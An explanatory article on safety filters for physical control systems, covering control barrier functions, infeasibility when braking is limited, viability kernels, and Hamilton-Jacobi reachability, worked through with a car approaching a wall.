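# Recoverable states, infeasibility and backup policies in safety-constrained control

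## What does a safe-set controller promise?

Safety-constrained control aims to keep a machine out of states its designers have forbidden, such as a car touching the vehicle ahead, a drone inside a wall or a robot arm bent past its joint limits. Engineers usually describe the permitted states as a set, then build a controller that never lets the machine leave it. They have applied this approach to cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots. Motors and brakes have limits, and heavy machines can't stop instantly, so a machine can be in a permitted state and still be certain to leave the set a moment later, whatever its controller does.

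### A car and a wall

Take a car driving straight at a wall. Two numbers are enough to predict its motion: its distance p from the wall, and its velocity v, which is the rate at which p changes and so is negative while the car approaches. Together they make up the car's state, x = (p, v). The controller picks an acceleration u. With a dash for a rate of change over time, the motion is

p' = v,  v' = u.

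Most of the literature works with a general form that covers the car and a great deal else:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

The drift, f(x), is how the state changes when the action u is zero. The term g(x) describes how strongly and in which directions the action affects the state. For the car, f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1), so the drift moves the car at its current speed and the action directly changes only the velocity.

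An action is admissible if the actuators can deliver it. For the car, that means an acceleration between −u_max and u_max, and in general it means that u belongs to some set U. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that a designer can make any control law admissible by clamping its output to the nearest deliverable value. A clamped command can still drive the car into the wall, because clamping only ensures that the brakes can carry it out.

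The safe set contains the states that meet the safety requirement at this moment, even if they lead to a violation later. Engineers usually define it with a single function h, as the states where h(x) ≥ 0, which makes h positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the wall, h(x) = p works. Usage varies. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, call these states the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for a set that the machine can stay inside forever. Hobbs and colleagues do the same, while Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in the tutorial *Control Barrier Functions*, use "allowable set" when they need to distinguish the two.

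The nominal policy is the controller that performs the machine's task, and it may be a human driver, a neural network or anything else that outputs actions. A safety filter sits between the nominal policy and the actuators, checks each action, and changes it when safety requires. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates proposed commands and a mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. Separating the filter from the nominal policy is attractive because, as Hobbs and colleagues argue, verifying the filter gets no harder when the nominal policy grows more complicated, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they replace the nominal policy. The filter needs a safe action to substitute for an unsafe command, so *Physical AI* lists feasible corrective actions among the filter's requirements, along with fresh state estimates and a fallback for when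 the optimisation fails.

### Safe now and safe later

"The car is safe" can mean that it has not hit the wall. It can also mean that some way of driving, within the limits of the brakes, would keep it from ever hitting the wall. Or it can mean that the current driver, human or software, will keep it from hitting the wall.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so h is positive, but stopping in time would take a deceleration of about 167 times gravity, and ordinary road cars manage roughly one. A car 100 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second and able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. It stays safe under a policy that brakes fully from 50 metres but hits the wall under one that waits until 30 metres, even though full braking at any point up to the 40-metre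 mark would have saved it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control in similar terms: actions that violate no constraint now can lead to states from which no later action avoids failure.

Control theorists use two kinds of invariance to distinguish whether a system could stay in a set from whether it does. A set is forward invariant under a given policy if a system that starts in the set and follows that policy never leaves. A set is controlled invariant if some policy, using only admissible actions, can keep the system inside it forever. As Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) note in *On the Degree of Safety*, controlled invariance concerns whether a suitable controller exists.

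The whole region in front of the wall, p ≥ 0, is not controlled invariant because it includes the car at two feet. The set of cars parked in front of the wall is controlled invariant, since a parked car can keep its handbrake on. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider it fairly easy to find some controlled invariant set but much harder to find one large enough to be useful. They note that customers may return a robot that stays safe by never doing anything. The largest controlled invariant set inside the safe set is called the viability kernel, and it consists of exactly the states from which recovery is possible.

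### The condition at the boundary

Control engineers can't check invariance by watching a system forever, so they use a test taken from a 1942 paper by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. The paper, written in German, is about when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The test requires only that at every boundary point, the velocity of the state points into the set or runs along its edge. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) gives this geometric reading and adds that interior points satisfy the condition trivially.

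In symbols, take a system x' = F(x), with the policy already plugged in, and a set h(x) ≥ 0 with a smooth h. Then

the set is forward invariant if and only if h' ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

Here h' = ∇h(x)·F(x) is the rate at which h changes along the motion, and ∇h is the gradient, the vector of h's partial derivatives. When the action has not yet been chosen, the matching test for controlled invariance is that at every boundary state some admissible action makes h' ≥ 0. The car fails this test because h' at the wall is v whatever the choice of u, so a car still moving towards the wall violates the condition.

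The theorem requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary. The function h = p³ defines the same side of the wall as h = p, but its rate of change, 3p²v, is zero at the wall at any speed, so a car driving straight through would pass the test. The equation must also have only one solution from each starting state. Nagumo himself distinguished between sets in which at least one trajectory stays for a while and sets that no trajectory leaves. Both can happen from the same state when solutions are not unique. Under the rule p' = −√|p|, for example, a point starting at p = 0 can stay there forever or leave along p = −t²/4. Control theorists exclude such cases by requiring the functions involved to be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steeply they can change.

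### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition leaves a controller with nothing to do until the state has reached the boundary. Control laws built directly on it tend to switch abruptly there, and they may chatter, flicking back and forth between two actions. An older family of methods required h' ≥ 0 everywhere in the set. That is safe, and absurdly strict: the car could never get any closer to the wall than it is now. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a weaker requirement:

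h' ≥ −α(h(x)).

The function α is a class-K function, meaning that it is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast h may fall. Deep inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the state approaches the boundary and is zero on the boundary, which is Nagumo's condition again. An "extended" class-K function also takes negative arguments, so it covers states outside the set. There α(h) is negative and h has to rise, so a controller that can still meet the condition steers the state back after a small disturbance has pushed it out.

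A control barrier function, or CBF, is a function h for which this requirement can always be met. Precisely, there must be an extended class-K function α such that at every state x in some region D containing the safe set,

the largest value of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), over all admissible u, is at least −α(h(x)).

The simplest example is a cart whose motor sets its velocity directly. Its equation is p' = u, with h = p, and with α(h) = γh the condition becomes u ≥ −γp. Suppose the nominal policy drives the cart toward the wall at 5 metres per second. With γ = 0.5 per second, the condition has no effect until the cart is 10 metres away, then reduces its speed in proportion to the remaining distance, to 2 metres per second at 4 metres. With γ = 2 per second, the cart keeps its speed until it is 2.5 metres away. In both cases the distance then shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

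To turn the condition into a safety filter, a computer solves a small optimisation problem at each instant, the CBF-QP:

choose the admissible u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u_nom is the nominal action. Since the state x is known at that instant, the barrier condition is linear in u. If the actuator limits are linear too, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very fast. Ames and colleagues mention related programs running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars. If the nominal action already satisfies the constraints, the filter passes it through unchanged. Hsu and colleagues describe an ideal filter that interferes even less, overriding only actions that would immediately take the system out of the largest controlled invariant set, but a designer has to know that set to build the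 filter.

A state with h = 3 is not necessarily safer than one with h = 1. Lin and colleagues prove that, given a valid CBF, one can reset its value to any positive number, and its gradient to any vector, at any finite number of interior states and still have a valid CBF for the same set.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Ames and colleagues state the central guarantee in their 2019 tutorial. Let h be a continuously differentiable CBF on D whose gradient does not vanish where h = 0. Then the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant under any Lipschitz continuous controller that chooses, at every state in D, an admissible action satisfying the barrier condition. This holds because α(h) is zero on the boundary, so the barrier condition gives h' ≥ 0 there, and Nagumo's theorem then implies forward invariance.

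Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded and some control law keeps the system inside it, then h is a CBF on that set, so the barrier condition does not rule out any such set. This can fail for unbounded sets. Ames and colleagues gave an example in 2016 of an unbounded invariant set for which no α works.

Solving the CBF-QP for a chosen h guarantees safety under the theorem only if h is a CBF. That condition already assumes that a safe admissible action exists at every state in the set, which was in doubt for the car at two feet. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) reduces the common misuse to a tautology, in which one assumes a controller that keeps the system safe and concludes that the system is safe. Under that assumption every state counts as safe, including Kim's extreme example of a vehicle at the wall, moving into it at the speed of light.

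h is only a candidate CBF until someone has shown that an admissible action always satisfies the condition. Distance to an obstacle is the typical candidate. At a state where no admissible action satisfies the condition, the CBF-QP is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, and the controller has no defined output. Textbook presentations can hide this possibility. The basic quadratic program in the 2019 tutorial lets u be any real vector, so a single linear inequality always has a solution as long as u appears in it. A solution is no longer guaranteed when u is bounded, for example by a limit on braking.

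The cart is an easy example for the same reason. Standing still is always admissible and safe for it, so a suitable action exists everywhere in the set. Kim compared robots with and without this advantage in 100 random simulated trials per setting, using a 10-by-10-metre arena with ten round obstacles. A robot whose velocity the controller set directly never collided, even under a rule that checked only whether the next step would be clear. When the controller instead set the acceleration, up to 5 metres per second squared, a similar rule that looked two steps of a hundredth of a second ahead led to collisions in 87 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the top speed. The absence of collisions with the first robot is therefore poor evidence about the second. Kim objects to stating safety theory for machines with momentum and then running the experiments on machines without it.

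### When the action does not appear

For the car with brakes, h = p runs into a further difficulty. The barrier condition becomes v ≥ −α(p), and u is nowhere in it. Braking changes the velocity at once, but it changes the distance only through the velocity. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action shows up, which is one for the cart and two for the car. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, meet the same obstacle in adaptive cruise control, where the constraint is a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. Their remedy, the high-order CBF, applies the barrier idea repeatedly. For the wall, with linear class-K functions, define ψ = v + k₁p and require ψ' ≥ −k₂ψ. Written out, this is

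u + (k₁ + k₂)v + k₁k₂p ≥ 0,

and now the action appears. With k₁ = k₂ = 1 per second, a car 10 metres from the wall and closing at 6 metres per second has to brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. A Lipschitz controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the car in the smaller set where both p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −k₁p, provided that it started there.

Here too the theorem applies only if every state in the smaller set has an admissible action that satisfies the inequality, and stating the inequality does not guarantee that such an action exists. A car 100 metres away and closing at 90 metres per second is in the smaller set, but the formula requires it to brake at 80 metres per second squared or more, about eight times gravity. Ames and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that their construction for higher relative degree might fail if the actuators have limits, and they left the design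 of barrier functions for that case as an open question.

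## How can a controller run out of safe actions from one step to the next?

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared. Its controller picks an acceleration every 0.1 seconds and holds it until the next decision. The safe set is everything in front of the wall, p ≥ 0, where p is the car's distance from the wall. The controller can go from being able to stop the car in time at one decision to being unable to at the next.

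### Ten metres to stop

Write s for the closing speed, which is −v in the notation used so far, and a for the strongest braking. After t seconds of full braking the closing speed is s − at, so the car stops at time s/a, which here is 2 seconds. The distance it covers until then is the integral of its speed:

∫ (s − at) dt, from t = 0 to t = s/a, = s²/a − s²/(2a) = s²/(2a).

Since s² = v², this is the familiar formula v²/(2a). For the car, it gives 100/10 = 10 metres, and at twice the speed it gives 40 metres. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the same integral in a computer-checked proof that a braking robot never hits a stationary obstacle.

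The car is moving at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop under full braking. At 10.5 metres from the wall, it can still stop with half a metre to spare. If the nominal policy coasts for a tenth of a second instead, the car is then 9.5 metres from the wall at the same speed. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no sequence of admissible actions can now prevent a collision.

Now add a safety filter that checks only the next position. It lets the nominal action through whenever the car will still be in front of the wall at the next decision. Coasting for one step uses up 1 metre, and full braking saves only 0.025 metres of that, so the filter has little influence over where the car will be next. The car coasts on like this:

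| Time | Distance to wall | Braking needed to stop in time | Next-position check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10.5 m | 4.8 m/s² | passes |
| 0.1 s | 9.5 m | 5.3 m/s² | passes |
| 0.5 s | 5.5 m | 9.1 m/s² | passes |
| 0.9 s | 1.5 m | 33 m/s² | passes |
| 1.0 s | 0.5 m | 100 m/s² | no admissible action |

The filter's optimisation problem becomes infeasible at half a metre, about a twentieth of a second before impact. By then the car has been in unrecoverable states for 0.9 seconds. The decision to coast at 10.5 metres made the crash unavoidable, so an engineer who examines only the step where the solver failed will miss the cause.

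Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a smaller example. A cart moving at 1 metre per second can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop, but it has only 0.15 metres left before it breaks its required clearance from a wall. Recomputing the plan doesn't help, because no plan can make the brakes stronger. The cart may still stop before it hits the wall if the required clearance is large enough.

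### Momentum and limited brakes

If the controller could set the car's speed directly, half a metre would be enough, because it could command a speed of zero and the car would stand still. But the car has momentum, so an action of zero leaves it moving at 10 metres per second. Kim calls this the trap of inertia. The drift keeps moving the car towards the wall while the controller changes its speed, which is easy to miss because the action enters the equation v' = u so simply.

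The braking limit determines the point of no return. Brakes twice as strong would halve the stopping distance to 5 metres and let the car coast for another half a second. A controller therefore has to account for the limit when it plans. In Lee's comparison, an optimiser that includes the limit can start braking while the brakes can still stop the car in time. If the designer instead clips the command afterwards, the car no longer follows the motion that the optimiser predicted, so the optimiser's checks on later positions no longer apply.

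Unlimited brakes would stop any car in time if it were still some distance from the wall, but not if it were already touching the wall and moving into it, because even a huge acceleration takes time to change the velocity. Lin and colleagues measure this with the invariance authority demand, the smallest multiple of the actuators' full strength that would prevent the system from leaving a set at any point on its boundary. If the value is 1 or less, the set is controlled invariant. For the region in front of the wall, the value is infinite, so no brake upgrade makes that set controlled invariant.

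A controller with unlimited actuators can also crash from a state it could have recovered from. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulated an object approaching a wall at 25 metres per second, with no limit on its acceleration. The wall was at 1 metre, and a high-order CBF was supposed to keep the object beyond 3 metres. The object avoided the wall when it started from 7 or 10 metres but hit it when it started from 5 metres, although a steady deceleration of about 78 metres per second squared would have stopped it in the 4 metres available. The controller commands a deceleration of about 120 metres per second squared at first, then reduces it too early as the object slows down. The theorem behind the controller's formula doesn't cover this start because it requires the initial speed to be low enough for the distance. Moon and colleagues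 prevent the crash by adding a term that grows without bound near the wall, which works only while the actuators can deliver the commanded deceleration.

### A constraint that ignores speed

The function h = p has the same value for a car parked 9.5 metres from the wall and for one passing that point at 10 metres per second, so a controller that uses only h can't treat them differently, even though the parked car is safe and the moving one is certain to crash. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) warns that a vehicle with limited inputs may be unable to stay inside a set that a user defines this way. Lin and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a corridor between two such position limits, and it left the corridor even when it braked as hard as it could from the start.

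Their repair is to subtract the stopping distance. For the single wall this gives

h = p − s²/(2a) while the car is approaching, and h = p otherwise.

The new h is 0.5 at the first decision in the table and −0.5 at the second. A filter that checks this function one step ahead would not let the car coast at 10.5 metres. It would require braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, half the brakes' maximum. One step of look-ahead is enough here if the constraint accounts for speed.

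Roboticists were using this idea long before control barrier functions became popular. In *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) limited their controller to velocities from which the robot could still stop safely. Their robot RHINO drove among people at up to 95 centimetres per second.

### Look-ahead and the time between decisions

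Another option is to keep the position constraint and look further ahead. Model predictive control plans a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, applies only the first, then plans again from the new state. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, warn that a car with a short horizon may brake too late and reach a state where its planning problem has no solution.

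If the controller in the car example has a horizon of one second, or ten steps, it can let the car coast as long as some plan keeps it in front of the wall for that second. The car then coasts until it is 7.5 metres from the wall and only then brakes fully. At that distance, a plan still meets every constraint, but it brings the car to the wall after exactly one second, still moving at 5 metres per second. One step later, at 0.4 seconds, no plan exists. The failure now appears 0.3 seconds after the crash became unavoidable instead of 0.9, which is still too late to prevent it. Lee notes more generally that a feasible plan over the horizon doesn't establish that a safe continuation exists afterwards.

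At this speed, the car needs 2 seconds, or 20 steps, to stop. To rule out every such plan, the horizon has to cover those 20 steps plus the step being decided, for a total of 21. At twice the speed, it has to cover 4 seconds of braking. Designers often instead require each plan to end somewhere the vehicle can safely remain, which is one way to ensure recursive feasibility.

Holding an action between decisions costs distance too. After the decision at 10.5 metres, the car passes the 10-metre mark halfway through the step, when the controller isn't due to decide anything for another 0.05 seconds. Coasting for one more step is safe only from 11 metres or more. Mitsch and colleagues give a general version for a robot that may also be accelerating during the step. To choose acceleration safely, it needs a distance greater than

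s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs),

where b is its braking, A its strongest acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. The first term is the stopping distance. The second covers the distance travelled while the robot waits for its next decision, and the extra braking needed to lose the speed it has gained. If the car can accelerate as hard as it brakes, the total is 12.05 metres, about 2 metres more than the stopping distance alone.

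The value of ε has to include sensor and actuator delays as well as computing time. Mitsch and colleagues point out that without an upper bound on ε nothing could be proved, since the controller might never run. Average computing time is unsuitable because, as Lee notes, an occasional overrun can leave the controller acting on an outdated state. At 10 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second adds a metre of travel.

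Checking positions only at the decision times can also miss a collision. The car moves a metre per step, so a pillar half a metre thick can fit between two positions that both pass the check. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) explains that satisfying the barrier condition only at the sampling instants is similarly not sufficient for safety. Suppose the cart from the previous section, whose motor sets its velocity directly, follows the rule u ≥ −γp with γ = 20 per second. At 0.4 metres from the wall, the rule permits a speed of 8 metres per second toward it. If the controller holds that speed for a tenth of a second, the cart ends up 0.4 metres beyond the wall. Adding a margin to the condition can prevent this, but a larger margin requires larger control actions.

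### Robots that can stop at once

With a sensible sampling rate, though, the cart is easy to keep safe. Kim calls a system passively safe with respect to a set if it never leaves the set when the action is zero. A sufficient condition is that ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 throughout the set, so that the drift alone never lowers h. Such a system always has a safe action as long as zero is admissible.

Every driftless system has this property, since nothing moves unless the controller moves it. The next-position check therefore always has a solution, and every safe state is recoverable. When Moon and colleagues made velocity the action instead of acceleration in their wall problem, the object avoided the wall from all four starting positions, including 2 metres, where it began inside the 3-metre safety distance and moved back out.

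Engineers often model robot arms the same way, as if the joints immediately took on the velocities that the outer controller commands, because a fast inner controller tracks those velocities. Under that model the arm is passively safe around fixed obstacles. The real arm has mass, so the result applies to it only as far as the inner controller can change its joint speeds quickly enough. Mitsch and colleagues replaced velocity with acceleration as the action in their model because a real robot can't drop from a speed of 20 to 2 instantly. They use "passive safety" differently, to mean that the robot has stopped by the time any collision happens.

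Even a driftless robot can run out of safe actions when obstacles move. If a wall advances at 3 metres per second and the cart can retreat at only 2, standing still is no longer safe and retreating only delays the collision. Kim describes the obstacle's motion as a virtual drift that the controller can't influence.

### What happened in simulation

In Kim's simulations, a robot without momentum stayed safe and one with momentum mostly crashed. The simulations also covered a robot arm and barrier functions. Kim ran 100 trials per setting, each with new start and goal positions. The mobile robots were discs of radius 0.25 metres, and the obstacles had a radius of 0.4 metres. A quadratic program always chose the action, subject to either a barrier condition or a naive rule that only required the predicted position to be clear of obstacles.

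The arm had three joints, each turning at up to 2 radians per second, and the driftless mobile robot had a top speed of 5 metres per second. Neither ever collided, and the program never became infeasible for either. This was true for barrier gains from 1 to 5 and for the naive rule, so the barrier function made no difference to collisions or feasibility.

Lowering the top speed of the robot with momentum hardly reduced collisions under the naive rule. It collided in 88 per cent of trials with a top speed of 5 metres per second, and in 87 per cent with a top speed of 1. At 1 metre per second it could stop within 10 centimetres, but stopping takes 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as the rule's look-ahead of 0.02 seconds. Stopping from higher speeds takes even longer.

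The reported infeasibility rate was zero in all of these trials. In the worked example, however, the problem becomes infeasible just before impact, so the zero may partly reflect how the simulation recorded failures. Either way, an operator relying on solver failures as a warning would have received no warning.

Kim then gave the same robot a high-order CBF with two equal gains. Larger gains let the robot approach faster and brake later. With gains of 1 or 2, the robot never collided and the program never became infeasible, whatever the top speed. For larger gains, the table lists the percentage of trials with a collision, then the percentage in which the program became infeasible.

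| Top speed | Gain 3 | Gain 4 | Gain 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 50 / 1 |
| 2 m/s | 31 / 0 | 68 / 1 | 80 / 1 |
| 3 m/s | 33 / 4 | 68 / 4 | 82 / 2 |
| 4 m/s | 32 / 6 | 63 / 5 | 77 / 2 |
| 5 m/s | 30 / 5 | 60 / 8 | 74 / 7 |

The results for the cautious gains show that momentum doesn't make a collision inevitable. But the collision rate reached 82 per cent while reported infeasibility never exceeded 8 per cent, so here too solver failures were a poor guide to how often the robot crashed.

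Kim concludes from any collision that the tested combination of gains, speed and actuators does not guarantee safety, but does not conclude from zero collisions that it does. If the true collision rate were 3 per cent, 100 trials would still finish without a collision about one time in twenty. More trials would narrow the range of plausible collision rates, but only for starts and obstacles drawn in the same way. Forward invariance has to hold from every state in the set, including ones that random trials rarely reach.

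Mitsch and colleagues also note that testing and simulation can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Their proof covers every speed, braking strength and reaction time that their model allows. It can't establish that a particular robot behaves like the model, for example that its brakes deliver the deceleration b on a wet floor.

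## Which states are recoverable, and can they be computed?

The viability kernel is the set of all recoverable states, and for the car and the wall it follows directly from the stopping distance. While the car approaches the wall at velocity v, with a as its strongest braking, it is recoverable exactly when

p ≥ v²/(2a).

A car that is standing still or moving away is recoverable anywhere in front of the wall.

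On the edge of the kernel, where p = v²/(2a), the car's only safe action is full braking. The spare distance p − v²/(2a) changes at the rate v(1 − u/a), which is negative for every u below a, so any other action takes the car out of the kernel. Further inside, every admissible action is safe for at least a short time.

Few systems have such a simple formula. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) points out that a robot moving in a plane can swerve around a small obstacle, so its direction matters as well as its speed. He also imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If no manoeuvre can prevent a collision once it is inside, every state in the cave is unrecoverable, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can't avoid entering.

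### Where the idea came from

In the early 1970s, control theorists wanted to keep a system inside a prescribed region despite unpredictable disturbances. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) treated the problem over a finite time. Bertsekas then asked when a controller can keep the system in a region forever, in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (1972).

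Bertsekas uses a function R, where R(Z) is the set of states in Z from which some admissible action keeps the next state in Z for every possible disturbance. A controller can keep the system in a set X forever, from every starting state in X, if and only if R(X) = X. When R(X) is smaller than X, the largest subset of X in which a controller can keep the system forever is called the viability kernel, although Bertsekas didn't use that name. He also proved that a fixed rule that depends only on the current state is enough to keep the system there.

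The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the name "viability kernel" at a meeting in 1985. *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) says the original motivation was economic and biological. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1990) notes that the kernel is the maximal controlled invariant subset that control theorists were already studying. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys control theorists' work on invariant sets, along with stability and constrained control.

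In robotics, Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. When the safe set is the set of collision-free states, the inevitable collision states are the safe states outside the kernel, plus the collision states themselves. The definition also covers moving obstacles. The paper applies it to a robot that can see only part of its surroundings, where the planner has to avoid any state in which an unexpected obstacle would make a collision unavoidable.

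### Deleting the lost states

Applying Bertsekas's function repeatedly gives an algorithm for a system that moves in steps:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Delete every state from which all admissible actions lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat the second step until a round deletes nothing.

The algorithm never deletes a recoverable state, because such a state always has an action that leads to another recoverable state. When the algorithm stops, every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so the system can stay in the set forever.

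In a small version of the car example, the distance from the wall is between 0 and 6 cells, and the closing speed is between 0 and 3 cells per step. That makes 28 states, all of them safe. In each step the car moves forward by its current speed, and then its speed falls by 1, stays the same or rises by 1, within the speed range. It crashes if it moves past cell 0.

Round 1 deletes every state in which the speed is greater than the distance, since the next move ends in the wall whatever the driver does. Round 2 deletes, among others, the state with distance 2 and speed 2. From there the car moves to distance 0 and can slow only to speed 1, which is a state that round 1 deleted. The table shows the round in which the algorithm deletes each state.

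| Closing speed | Distance 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 1 | 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | kept |

Round 4 deletes nothing, so the remaining 18 states are the kernel. At speed s, the car needs at least s(s+1)/2 cells to stop, which is 0, 1, 3 or 6 cells for speeds 0 to 3. A car that braked continuously at the same rate would need s²/2. The grid car needs s/2 more because each reduction in speed only takes effect on the following move.

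If a state is deleted in round k, the driver can delay the crash until move k at the latest. From distance 5 and speed 3, for example, that is the third move. The next-position filter from the previous section rejects only the states deleted in round 1. A planner with a horizon of N steps can find a plan from every state that survives N rounds, and from no others.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the deletion to pairs of states and actions. It deletes a pair if the action leads to a deleted state, and it deletes a state once no pairs remain for it. This leaves the recoverable states and the actions permitted in each. In the example, a car at distance 6 can only brake if its speed is 3, but can brake or coast if its speed is 2.

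### When deletion fails to finish

With finitely many states, the algorithm always stops, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. With infinitely many, it may not stop, and it can approach the wrong set. For example, suppose a machine's first action sets a whole number n, with no upper limit, and the machine then runs for exactly n more steps before failing. No round deletes the starting state, because n can always be large enough for the machine to last that many steps, but the machine eventually fails for every n. Bertsekas constructed a one-dimensional system with the same problem. He also proved that the rounds converge to the kernel under a compactness condition, which typically holds when the safe set and the set of actions are closed and bounded and the dynamics are continuous.

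Continuous time causes a different problem because there is no next step to check. The obvious rule is to delete the boundary states at which every possible velocity points out of the set. For the car, these are the states at the wall with v < 0, but the rule keeps states with the same velocity just short of the wall. The theory works with closed sets, which include their boundaries, so closing the set after each round puts the deleted states back. Frankowska and Quincampoix note that this natural algorithm therefore never removes anything.

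The fix is to delete a small ball around each such state. The ball's radius depends on how sharply the velocities point outward, how fast the system can move and how quickly its velocity can vary from place to place. The radius is small enough that every trajectory starting in the ball leaves the set, so the deletion can't remove a recoverable state. The remaining sets converge to the kernel.

### From a yes or no to a margin

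Deletion only sorts states into recoverable and lost. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also calculates by how much. For each way of controlling the system up to a final time T, take the lowest value that h reaches. The safety value function V is the best of these lowest values:

V(x, t) = sup over admissible controls of min h(x(s)), for s from t to T.

If h is the distance to the wall, V is the closest approach under the best possible driving. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, give the equation that V satisfies, which in the notation used here is

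0 = min{ h(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V·(f(x) + g(x)u) },

with V(x, T) = h(x). Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at least one is always zero. The first term, h − V, is zero when the margin is already at its lowest point on the best trajectory. If the lowest point is still ahead, the second term is zero, which means that V stays constant along the best trajectory.

V often has kinks, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. V has no gradient at these kinks, so mathematicians use a generalised kind of solution, called a viscosity solution, which still picks out the correct function.

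If V is positive, some control keeps the system safe until T. If V is negative, every control leads to a violation by T. When V is zero, the best trajectory just touches the boundary. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) counts this case as safe, which matches the convention h ≥ 0, while Lee and colleagues count it as a failure.

The best safe action is the admissible u that makes ∇V·g(x)u largest. This expression is linear in u, so if each actuator has its own limits, the best action sets each one to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Control engineers call this bang-bang control.

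For the car, with a long enough horizon, V = p − v²/(2a) while it approaches the wall and V = p otherwise. This is the speed-dependent h from the previous section. A value of −0.5 means that the car would stop half a metre past the wall even with full braking. The derivative of V with respect to v is −v/a, which is positive during the approach, so the best action is the largest acceleration away from the wall, which is full braking.

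The horizon has to be long enough because V, like the one-second planner in the previous section, does not account for a crash after T. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) therefore uses only the converged value function, which no longer depends on time.

For a system that moves in steps, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, calculate V backwards from the final step K, where it equals h:

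V(x, k) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state, k + 1) }.

Here d is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and taking the minimum over d gives the worst case. Without disturbances, this computation matches the deletion algorithm but also gives each state a number. For the grid car, the states deleted in the first N rounds are those with a negative V when N steps remain. With enough steps, V at speed 3 is 0 at distance 6 and −1 at distance 5.

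### The cost of a grid

To solve the equation numerically, engineers traditionally store V at every point of a grid. With M points per state variable and n variables, that takes Mⁿ values. In Lee's example, with 101 points per variable, two variables need 10,201 values, four need over 100 million, and six need over a trillion, which take up several terabytes. A robot arm has at least two state variables per joint, a position and a velocity, so an arm with three joints already has six. A drone model with 13 variables would need more than 10²⁶ values.

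This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. Extra precision also takes much more computation, since halving the grid spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of points by about 64. *From Space to Time* (2025) considers grids unsuitable beyond five or six state variables, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance* puts the usual limit at just under six. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) extends the theory to more tasks, but acknowledges that the computational problem remains for all of them.

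### Inner and outer approximations

Beyond a few dimensions, designers have to approximate the kernel, and the direction of the error matters. An inner approximation contains only recoverable states, while an outer one contains all of them and possibly some unrecoverable states.

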